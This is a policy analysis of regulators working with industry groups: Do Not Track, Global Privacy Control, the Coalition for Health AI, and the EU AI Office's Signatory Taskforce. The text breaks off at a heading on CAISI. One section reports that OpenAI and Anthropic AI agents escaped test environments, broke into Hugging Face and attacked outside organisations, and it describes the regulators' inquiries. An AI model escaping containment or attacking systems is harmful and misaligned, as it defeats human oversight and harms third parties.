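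By April 2012 most members agreed that the signal was aimed mainly at third parties, meaning companies other than the site the user had chosen to visit. They disagreed about who counted as a third party and what a third party could do with data after receiving the signal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Tracking Progress on Do Not Track*. Some privacy advocates wanted third parties to collect almost nothing. Some web companies were willing to stop showing targeted ads but wanted to keep gathering data for analysis. Under the companies' interpretation, a user who turned on Do Not Track would see different ads, but much of the data collection would continue.

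Microsoft then announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal by default. But the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's self-regulatory body, had promised in February 2012 to make its members honour the signal only if browsers did not switch it on by default. When press reports claimed that W3C had rejected Microsoft's choice, Microsoft replied in *To Track or Not to Track?* (2012) that a weekly conference call had not produced a final decision.

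The argument damaged trust inside the group. In June 2012 Jeffrey Chester, a privacy advocate, wrote that he still supported the compromise under which browsers would ship with the signal off. Mike Zaneis, a lawyer for the advertising industry, nevertheless questioned whether Chester was negotiating in good faith, and asked what incentive companies had to stay if they would face a "bloody fight" even after adopting a standard. By September Chester's organisation and two others were asking the FTC to say that websites should honour the signal whether or not it was on by default. Advocates were suspicious too. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog offered a definition of tracking, received one reply, and wrote that people who kept calling for a definition without offering one would appear to be stalling.

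In May 2013 the members agreed that they had made enough progress to continue (Swire, *Consensus Action Summary*, 2013). That summer they were still arguing about unique identifiers, the codes that let a company recognise a particular browser. The Digital Advertising Alliance withdrew in September. The remaining members later concentrated on whether the Do Not Track signal could help websites meet European consent rules, and the group closed on 17 January 2019.

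### What the FTC gained and lost

Felten could question engineers from browser makers and advertising companies as they argued over details that rarely appear in a formal submission. But the group put its minutes and mailing list online, so anyone could read most of what he heard. Before the group existed, Felten (2011) had written that the FTC often followed such mailing lists. Attending probably did more to help the officials influence the group than to inform them.

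Public pledges would have been a more solid gain. Leibowitz told Congress that nobody would have a legal duty to follow the standard "absent a promise to comply". US law forbids deceptive business practices, so the FTC can take action against a company that breaks its public promises. The agency could therefore have enforced a clear standard that companies had publicly adopted. The group never agreed on one, so the FTC had no common promise to hold companies to.

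Republican lawmakers and privacy groups also criticised the agency's part in the group. Nine House Republicans questioned its authority to work with an international body, and another accused it of making policy in an area reserved for Congress. Privacy groups complained that it was doing too little and asked for a "clear statement" that would settle the disputes. Leibowitz told the lawmakers that the FTC was not usurping their role because any standard would be voluntary. That was a good defence of the agency's legitimacy, but it made it hard for the FTC to give the group the firm direction that advocates wanted.

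Individual commissioners gave opinions instead. Brill urged the group to keep exemptions for market research and product development narrow, and suggested that companies delete or anonymise such data after 30 days. MediaPost reported that Thomas Rosch wrote to W3C that Microsoft's default would mean "Microsoft, not consumers" was making the choice. Companies heard the views of several commissioners but had no official FTC position to plan around.

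Waiting for the group also took time. Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, had asked for a standard by June 2012, and Leibowitz had predicted that the group would finish by the end of that year. In January 2013 Consumer Watchdog quoted his predictions back to him, called the talks stalled and asked the FTC to seek legislation. The advertisers left 33 months after the staff report. The group lasted more than five more years, and some people presumably left the Do Not Track setting on during that time, believing it protected them.

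It is less clear that the FTC gave up a rule it could otherwise have issued. Its general procedure for writing consumer-protection rules is slow, and the letters from the House suggest that a bill would have met strong resistance. The more certain loss is that the talks gave both the agency and Congress a reason to postpone the question. In an October 2012 letter, Senator Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the committee overseeing the FTC, told Leibowitz that privacy self-regulation had failed but still urged him to work with W3C on voluntary standards, according to Next TV's *Rockefeller*. The US government has since taken a similar route with the voluntary White House accord on AI.

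### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. Both are browser settings that add a line to each request, but GPC has legal backing in California. The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018 and amended in 2020, gives residents the right to stop a business from selling or sharing their personal information. It covers businesses with annual revenue of at least $25 million and some smaller ones that deal heavily in personal data. Under the state's regulations, a business that sells or shares data must treat the GPC signal as a valid request to opt out.

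The law also answers much of the question that the W3C group failed to resolve. A company that receives the signal does not have to decide what counts as tracking, because the statute defines selling and sharing. The company can still pass data to a "service provider", a contractor that may not use the data for its own purposes, so the protection is narrower than many advocates wanted from Do Not Track.

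The first penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora had let other companies track its shoppers, down to details such as the prenatal vitamins in a customer's basket, in exchange for help with advertising. This counted as a sale of data, but Sephora had told customers that it did not sell their data. It had also ignored GPC requests and had not fixed the problem in the 30 days the law then allowed.

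The Attorney General and CalPrivacy, the state's specialist privacy regulator, both brought later cases. The table covers cases where they objected to how a company handled opt-out signals, although each penalty also covered other violations. The details of the last four come from the law firm WilmerHale; De La Torre's *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (2026); and CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) and *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

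| Company | Date | Penalty | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Did not process GPC requests |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Did not treat signals as valid requests |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Did not honour signals |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Did not process signals or explain how it handled them |

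These sums are small for companies of this size, and the orders that come with them may matter more. FedEx and Hertz must list their tracking tools and test their opt-outs every quarter, and CalPrivacy ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop selling and sharing data collected from devices until it can certify that it complies.

In 2025 California also passed the Opt Me Out Act, which from January 2027 requires browsers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal. Under Do Not Track, browser makers had decided for themselves whether to offer one. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal rulemaking that would name GPC as a valid signal and require businesses to act on it before they load tracking tools used for selling or sharing data.

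### Did legal force make the difference?

The usual explanation is that Do Not Track failed because it depended on self-regulation. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives this explanation, and reports that compliance with Global Privacy Control, a later opt-out signal, is improving steadily but slowly. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found that 1,350 websites in its sample mentioned opt-out signals in their privacy policies by November 2023. Much of the growth came from sites adding the words "Global Privacy Control", possibly to comply with California's amended privacy law.

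What websites do is less encouraging than what their privacy policies say. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular websites from California internet addresses four times between August and November 2025. The first round was a baseline with no opt-out. In the other three, their software opted out by sending GPC, using the sites' own consent tools, or inserting the codes that the advertising industry uses to pass on a user's choice. No method did much to reduce the loading of advertising material, including tracking pixels. About 83% of the advertisers never received one of the industry's codes, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because in the GPC round the software attached the signal to every request, including those to advertisers.

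The results show that five years after California began enforcing its law, sending the signal changed little that a browser could detect. They do not prove that most of the advertisers broke the law, because an advertising company can load a pixel while acting as a service provider, and a crawler cannot detect what happens to the data afterwards. The crawls also took place before four of the five penalties in the table.

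Microsoft's default setting is one rival explanation for the failure of Do Not Track. It gave advertisers a reason to abandon their pledge, but the disagreement over what tracking meant began more than eight months before Microsoft announced the setting. The pledge also left open how much data advertisers could keep collecting.

A stronger alternative explanation is that GPC is narrower than Do Not Track. Companies may find it easier to accept a limit on selling and sharing data than a limit on tracking in general, so GPC might have won some support even without penalties. Consent tools have also helped, since many websites now buy ones that can detect the signal and opt the user out automatically. But the limit on selling and sharing comes from the statute, and privacy laws create much of the demand for those tools, so neither factor is independent of legal force.

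Aziz and Wilson used only California addresses, so their results cannot separate the law's effect from that of the signal. A stronger test would send the same signal to the same websites from a state with such a law and from one without. The penalties are clearer evidence of the law's effect, because regulators could impose them only where ignoring the signal was illegal. The evidence so far suggests that these laws have made companies answerable for ignoring the signal, but have not yet led to a large fall in tracking.

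## US health officials on the board of the Coalition for Health AI

In March 2024 two senior US health officials joined the board of the Coalition for Health AI, a private non-profit that develops standards for AI in medicine. They could not vote, so they had less formal say than the FTC's Edward Felten probably had in the Do Not Track group. They left after about four months. More than a year later, the next administration cited their seats as evidence that the health department had handed regulation over to industry.

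### Hospitals, technology companies and their labs

Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found the coalition in 2021 and now runs it. Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement cited in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Some startups share revenue with the coalition instead of paying a membership fee.

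The founding partners also include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the insurer UnitedHealth. They have guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reports to the directors, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. By October 2025 the coalition had about 3,000 member organisations, and Anderson said 700 of them were startups.

Researchers from companies such as Amazon, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft led the coalition's 15 or so working groups, in which each company had one seat. The coalition, known as CHAI, counted more than 1,000 active participants in 2025. One result of the groups' work was the model card, a short standard description of an AI tool that works like a nutrition label. Hospitals wanted to know how a developer had trained its model, and developers wanted to protect their trade secrets, so the groups settled on general descriptions of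 the training data.

In late 2023, the coalition's leaders proposed in the medical journal *JAMA* a network of about 30 private "assurance labs" that would test AI tools before hospitals bought them. They borrowed the idea from industries where independent assessors check products against safety standards. Such independence was harder to arrange in medical AI. A Mayo Clinic executive quoted in Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* said that Mayo already had such a lab, and that it tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own.

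### Four months on the board

The two officials were Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz, who directed the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence. MedTech Dive described them as non-voting federal liaisons. The other seven board members had one vote each.

The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, endorsed the coalition much more strongly than the board seats did. At its launch that March, he said overseeing medical AI was "too large to be contained within the FDA". Fierce Healthcare reported that he also said the agency would look to the coalition for an approach to regulating generative AI.

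Republicans in Congress objected within weeks. At a House hearing in May, Mariannette Miller-Meeks asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to the coalition. She pointed out that Google and Microsoft were founding members and that Mayo, which employed some of the coalition's leaders, was a heavy user of AI. She said she saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture". Jeff Shuren, who then ran the FDA's medical device centre, answered that the agency might consider anything useful the coalition produced, but "they don't work for us, we don't work for them."

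On 18 June Republican lawmakers told the FDA in a letter that they supported its objectives but cautioned "against outsourcing FDA equities" to groups that did not ensure small businesses a place in their governance. Michael Pencina, a co-founder of the coalition, replied that large technology companies had one vote in seven, that hundreds of startups were members, and that both officials had the government's approval to serve. His vote count was a fair answer on formal control, but it left out the founding partners' advisory seats.

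Both officials left within three weeks of the letter. Tripathi had become the health department's acting chief AI officer and said that working across all its agencies could create conflicts of interest. He added that his departure was no reflection on the coalition. The FDA said there was "no longer a need to engage at that level". The timing suggests that the letter played a part, but neither he nor the FDA mentioned Congress in explaining the departures.

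### The labs fall away

The department continued to back the idea of assurance labs after its officials left the board. In September 2024 the deputy health secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the government would launch a national network of them. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he did not know what the announcement meant. The department's AI plan, published days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, cited the coalition's *JAMA* article and raised the possibility of supporting "nationwide public-private approaches to validate AI".

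In December four House Republicans, including Miller-Meeks, asked Tripathi to withdraw support for the coalition's model. Fox reported that they objected to possible fee-based labs made up of competing companies and warned of regulatory capture. Tripathi had left the board five months earlier.

The coalition had not worked out how the labs would operate when about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024. They were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay and how labs would disclose conflicts of interest. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

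According to Anderson, the plan collapsed in early 2025 after conversations with hospitals. One of the best-funded hospitals in the country told him that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. He concluded that hospitals mainly wanted help monitoring tools they already used. The coalition announced no change until June, when it announced partnerships with several companies that sell such help. Anderson still insisted that month that "the assurance labs are not dead", though he has since called the idea a misstep.

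### "They don't speak for us"

In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the new FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, attacked the coalition in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the previous administration had given the coalition and its technology backers the power to regulate startups, and called this "regulatory outsourcing". They found it "even more problematic" that government appointees had sat on the board while the health department was planning outside audits of AI developers. They wrote that the department would not let any private group act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator".

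O'Neill told Politico that the coalition could become a cartel by pressuring startups to join, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned on social media of a "regulatory cartel". O'Neill also said of the coalition, "They don't speak for us," according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The coalition had not been given regulatory power, despite the charge that it had, and O'Neill himself stressed to Politico that it had no regulatory authority. He and Makary also refused to fund assurance labs that the coalition had largely abandoned months before, although its vague announcements made that easy to miss. They had their own policy to promote, since O'Neill favoured "much lighter regulation". But they were right that officials had held board seats while the department was considering outside testing.

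Anderson wrote to members that the coalition "has no regulatory mission or role". The coalition described its work as voluntary and meant to inform federal rules, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. That is legally true, but O'Neill complained that startups felt they had to join. Anderson told Gizmodo that they joined to learn what hospitals wanted to buy. Both explanations can be true, because a voluntary standard becomes hard to refuse once customers expect it, and customers are more likely to expect it if they think the government supports it.

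Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the attack, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer gave up his seat on the board. Anderson said that no hospitals or other care providers had left.

The coalition has outlasted both of its critics in government. Early in 2026 O'Neill was reportedly about to leave the department, and Makary resigned on 12 May, according to Legis1. In July the coalition began a programme to help public health agencies try out generative AI, with software licences donated by OpenAI and Anthropic (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). In August it set up a working group on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, which aims to write playbooks for healthcare organisations (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

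Hospitals still lack the testing that the labs were supposed to provide. In June 2026 the health department reported on the responses to its request for public comments, and help with evaluating AI tools was among the sector's main requests (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). With no comprehensive federal framework, 22 states had passed 33 laws on health AI by the end of July. Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending a state trial of an AI tool that helps renew prescriptions, because the board thought renewals need a fresh clinical assessment (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). By December Anderson was promoting state test schemes like Utah's as a source of the missing evidence (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).

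### Implied endorsement

Implied endorsement happens when outsiders take an official's presence in a group to mean that the agency backs what the group does. A non-voting seat is meant to protect the agency's independence, and it does keep the group's votes from binding the agency. But outsiders see the official's name on the list of directors, and few will check who can vote, so the agency has to answer for decisions it had no power to make.

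Press reports of the officials' departure do not credit either of them with shaping any board decision. The coalition's leaders had published the plan for the labs before the officials joined, and abandoned it after they left. The department therefore lost legitimacy without gaining influence. Giving the officials a vote might have increased their influence, but it would also have made the charge of outsourcing more plausible.

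In Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O'Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI* (December 2025), O'Neill said companies could say whatever they liked together, but he "did not want to leave an impression" that the coalition was the regulator or the only way to reach the government. He added that no one had to pay dues to talk to the department directly.

The seats only partly explain that impression. Califf's speech, Palm's announcement and the department's AI plan all linked the government to the coalition or its ideas, and two of the three came after the officials had left. Shuren's disclaimer in Congress was unlikely to change the impression, because the commissioner had already said that the agency would look to the coalition for guidance. The seats probably mattered most because critics could use them to make a policy look like favouritism. Those critics included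 political opponents and investors in startups, so their complaints are weak evidence of what patients or the general public thought.

### What the officials could have learned

A board mostly deals with money, membership and priorities. The working groups had the more useful technical knowledge, and officials there could have heard how much developers were willing to disclose and why hospitals thought that was too little. The government also had liaisons in those groups, and Anderson said technical staff from health agencies had taken part under the Trump administration as well. Critics in Congress and the department focused on the board seats and the labs. An agency that wants information may therefore do better to send engineers to working groups than directors to a board, although the public would find this less visible participation harder to check.

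The most valuable lesson was probably the cost of monitoring AI after a hospital has bought it, which made the coalition change its plans. Officials could have learned this without a board seat, because the FDA asked for public comments on how to evaluate medical AI in autumn 2025 and the coalition had allowed reporters into its Las Vegas discussions. Board members might have heard about the problem earlier, but the two officials had left before Anderson had the conversations he describes.

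The four months on the board had no visible effect on enforcement. The FDA kept its powers over AI tools that count as medical devices. In December 2025 it announced a programme under which some digital health products could at first avoid its requirements, but the new administration's preference for lighter regulation is a much more likely cause than a board seat the agency had given up 17 months earlier.

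### Experiments on public acceptance

Survey experiments can show how ordinary citizens react when industry takes part in an official decision. In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) randomly assigned people in Belgium to read one of five versions of a newspaper article about a fictitious European Environment Agency proposal to require organic packaging for all food. The versions differed only in whom the agency had consulted.

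The sample consisted of 2,138 members of a citizen panel and 228 leaders of companies in food, packaging, retail and hospitality. They answered three questions about the way the agency had made the decision and three about the decision itself, on seven-point scales. The researchers converted the answers to scores from 0 to 1. The average scores for the procedure were:

| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
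|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone who wished to comment | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Citizens rated a committee of business groups no better than no consultation. Adding citizen groups raised the score by 0.16, or about one step on the seven-point scale. Citizens also rated the mixed committee above a consultation open to everyone, which the researchers had not expected. Company leaders also gave the mixed committee the highest score, but there were so few of them that its lead over the business-only committee could be due to chance.

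The type of consultation affected how citizens rated the procedure, but it made no significant difference to their acceptance of the packaging rule, which averaged 0.71. Right-wing citizens liked the rule less, but were more willing to accept it if they approved of the procedure. Among the third of citizens who rated the procedure lowest, predicted acceptance of the rule fell from 0.72 on the far left to 0.36 on the far right. Among the third who rated the procedure highest, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.80. The link between approving of the procedure and accepting the rule is a correlation, and people who already liked the rule may have rated the procedure higher as a result.

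Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, ran similar experiments with representative samples in the UK, the United States and Germany. Respondents compared invented cases in which a parliament heard from business groups and from environmental or consumer groups, in equal or unequal numbers. Consulting both sides raised perceived legitimacy, but less when one side outnumbered the other, especially if the larger side was business. A policy that favoured the outnumbered groups generally did not make up for the imbalance.

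The earlier studies they review have more mixed results. In one study of climate negotiations, involving only business groups led to lower legitimacy than involving nobody. In a laboratory study, a one-sided advisory body also reduced students' acceptance of the decision itself, whichever side dominated.

These findings fit one part of the dispute over the coalition. In their June letter, the lawmakers complained about who was missing from its governance, and Pencina answered by listing who was there. But respondents in the experiments were told exactly who had taken part, while people disagreed about whether the coalition was balanced. Beyers and Arras warn that people's views of a consultation may depend more on media reports than on what happened.

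The Belgian results may not apply to the United States. Belgians are used to negotiated policymaking, the citizens had volunteered for the panel, and only 4.4% of the companies contacted replied. The later study included Americans, but it was about parliamentary hearings. In all of these experiments, a public body invites interest groups into its own process. None covers an official who joins a group run by companies and hospitals, so they cannot show how much implied endorsement damages an agency's public standing, or whether most people would notice it.

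## The EU AI Office's taskforce with AI companies

The American health officials gave up their board seats after four months. The European Union's AI Office is much more involved with its industry group and has much more power over the companies in it. It chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a standing group of AI companies set up to discuss the code of practice. The Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to fine those companies since 2 August 2026. In October 2026 the Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code.

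### What the law requires and what signing buys

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

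Because these duties are broad, the Act provides for a code of practice that spells them out. The final Code has 40 measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover the Article 53 duties. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies subject to Article 55.

Companies can choose whether to sign the General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories that enforcement would focus on whether they followed the Code, which would mean less paperwork and more predictability. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way. The AI Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the Code when it sets fines.

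*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can withdraw at any time, and the Office has to invite companies to sign each new version of the Code. This gives companies some bargaining power over revisions, because the Office would be embarrassed if well-known signatories left. But a company that leaves still has to obey the Act, whereas the advertisers who walked out of the Do Not Track talks had no comparable legal duty.

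### How the Code was drafted

The AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts drafted the Code. Drug companies, by contrast, help write drug-testing guidelines. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The experts published a first draft that November and the fourth and final version on 10 July 2025, about two months after the planned date.

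Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission justified these in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) by saying that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access and helped weaken the Code.

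The Commission explained why the chairs needed to hear from providers, but not why they needed to do so separately. A company may speak more freely about its models when fewer people are listening. But in a closed session, nobody from outside the industry can challenge what the company says, as in the FDA's working group with Biogen. The other participants also had far less time to speak. If the 1,000 people at the plenary had divided evenly into the four groups, a two-hour meeting would have given each person less than 30 seconds.

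It is unclear whether the workshops changed the text. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that at least one large provider did not get what it wanted, but the Code could still have been stricter without the workshops. Comparing the four drafts with what providers asked for in private would be a better test. The co-chairs of a European Parliament working group on the AI Act welcomed the finished Code but urged the Commission and others to resist efforts to dilute it, and warned that signing should not be merely symbolic, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

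### How the Taskforce works

The Taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, and the AI Office announced it three days later. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes its main rules of procedure, which are in a document called the Vademecum. Only companies that have signed the Code can be members. Membership is optional, but most signatories have joined. The Office must call at least one meeting a year and can call more, on its own initiative or at members' request.

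Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research and technical developments, and may comment on the Office's draft guidance, though their comments do not replace its formal public consultations. The Office also tells members what it expects of companies. The Taskforce may gather views from outsiders, but they have no seats on it. The Commission modelled the Taskforce on a similar group for its code on online disinformation.

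The Taskforce is the kind of business-only committee that did not raise citizens' approval in the Belgian experiment. Outsiders sit on a separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission first convened in June 2026, nearly five months after the Taskforce first met. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the Forum elected two co-chairs in November, one from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company. The Office briefed members on its enforcement work and asked for their views on AI agents or AI companions. The Forum gives civil society access to the Office, but not to the Office's discussions with the labs.

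### Four meetings in under six months

The Taskforce has met much more often than the required minimum. Its fourth meeting was on 17 July 2026, 168 days after the first, so the meetings were eight weeks apart on average.

Members had discussed risk forecasts at an earlier meeting, meaning a company's estimates of when its future models will reach a more dangerous level of capability. Such forecasts could help the Office plan, since it has to decide which tests to prepare before a model exists.

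At the fourth meeting, the Office explained how providers can supplement pre-release tests with post-market monitoring, which uses data on how people use a model after release to judge its risks. Members also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks. For example, a lab might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. If a rival then released a similar model without them, the lab could argue that its own unprotected release would add little danger, because anyone who wants such help can already get it. If every lab reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office told members to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate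 safeguards.

The last main topic was copyright. The Code requires signatories to tell rights holders which web crawlers they use to collect training data and how those crawlers treat robots.txt, a file in which a website states what crawlers may visit. Signatories must also offer automatic notifications when this information changes. Publishers and artists have an interest in how the Office interprets these duties, but they are not members.

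There is no sign of a fifth meeting by early December 2026, although at its earlier pace the taskforce would have met twice more by then. The Office may have found it awkward to hold friendly discussions with companies it was also questioning formally. It may also just have been busy, or slow to publish.

### What the Office learns and what outsiders can see

The published accounts suggest that information in the Taskforce flows mainly from the Office to the companies. The two summaries of the July meeting report what the Office presented and stressed, but attribute no particular view to any company. Companies have good reasons to say little, since their competitors are listening and the body that can fine them chairs the Taskforce. One commenter on the American product safety rule had predicted this chilling effect.

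The Office can still learn from the questions companies ask. If several ask what a marginal-risk clause permits, the Office knows that the Code is unclear and that some of them may be considering using one. A public consultation could reveal the same confusion, but probably more slowly. Explaining its interpretation to all members at once also treats competitors equally, unlike private calls with individual companies.

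The Office promised to publish the list of participants, a register of meetings and high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality. The W3C group on Do Not Track offered more. Short summaries are also easy to misread. According to one CADE account, marginal-risk clauses cover a company that considers advancing its models' capabilities because competitors have released unsafe systems. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, they cover a company that considers changing its approach to safety, which is considerably broader. An outsider cannot tell which meaning the Office intended.

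If the Office tells taskforce members that a practice is acceptable, a company that relied on the advice will object to being fined for following it. A full public record would let others check whether the Office gave that advice.

### From dialogue to formal demands

Until August 2026 the Office had to rely on cooperation. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, calls its approach up to then "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

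The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes and restrict a model's sale. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can issue a second and then fine it for not answering. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

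The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after it gained these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some had gone to developers of the most advanced models. They covered security, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of their models after release. The Office had explained post-release monitoring to Taskforce members five weeks earlier, so they had some warning of its interest in the subject. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

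According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Office had not asked every provider because it had already had a "very close dialogue" with some of them in recent months. This could be sensible, since the Office has little reason to demand what a company has already explained. But it also means that closeness to the Office spared some companies a formal request. Companies are legally obliged to answer a formal request, and their answers go on record. A conversation gives the Office less to rely on if a company later changes its account. Virkkunen did not name the companies left out, so outsiders cannot check whether leaving them out was justified.

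The Office also has limited staff. About 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Britain's financial regulator used more than 70 enforcement staff on the currency-dealing case alone. The Office will therefore need most companies to cooperate, even if it is willing to fight a few.

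### The agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In both cases the AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments.

Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission confirmed the requests in November. It had asked about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

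The AI Act's Scientific Panel contributed some of these questions after discussing the incidents at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, in June. They serve in a personal capacity and publish declarations of interest. Unlike the Office's staff, they do not need good relations with the companies for their everyday work, so they have less reason to avoid unwelcome questions. An institute without legal powers could also use a panel like this.

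On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The legal case is uncertain. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which might help the Commission because the agents reached real organisations, but the companies had not planned for that, so the exclusion may not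 apply. If the exemption did cover the incidents, the Commission would have no power over some of the most dangerous things a lab can do before it releases a model.

### Does this count against capture?

The record so far gives some reason to doubt that the companies have captured the Office through the Taskforce it chairs. The Office used its new powers within weeks, rejected voluntary documents from two major signatories, and let independent experts help write the questions. An agency that had adopted the companies' outlook would probably have accepted the documents. The detection-and-action model also gives reason for doubt, because the Office acted on a problem it knew about, at least as far as demanding answers.

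However, these incidents were very public, and the companies themselves had disclosed them. Even a captured enforcer would find it hard to ignore AI agents breaking into other organisations. The August requests are better evidence, because they went to many companies, most of which had not been in the news. A still better test would be a case unknown to outsiders, such as a company whose risk assessment is thin but whose models have caused no visible harm. The Office might notice such a weakness through its regular contact with the company, but outsiders would probably never learn whether it had acted on it.

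The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules or opened a formal investigation. Dropping the two cases would not prove capture either, because the research exemption could defeat even a determined enforcer. The Taskforce is also less than a year old, too new to show any effects of long acquaintance between regulators and companies.

Comparing how the Commission treats signatories and non-signatories would help detect favouritism, but it has promised signatories a different kind of enforcement. If it treated Meta more harshly than a Taskforce member for the same failure, the reason might be favouritism or that promise. The Commission could make the comparison easier by publishing what it found in each case it closes and whether following the Code affected the outcome.

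## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI labs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depends on the labs' consent, whereas the EU's AI Office can fine a lab that refuses to answer its questions. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. By May 2026 it had agreements with five leading developers that let it test models before public release. About five weeks after it announced the last three agreements, news broke that the Trump administration had told it to stop publishing its results.

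### From consortium to point of contact

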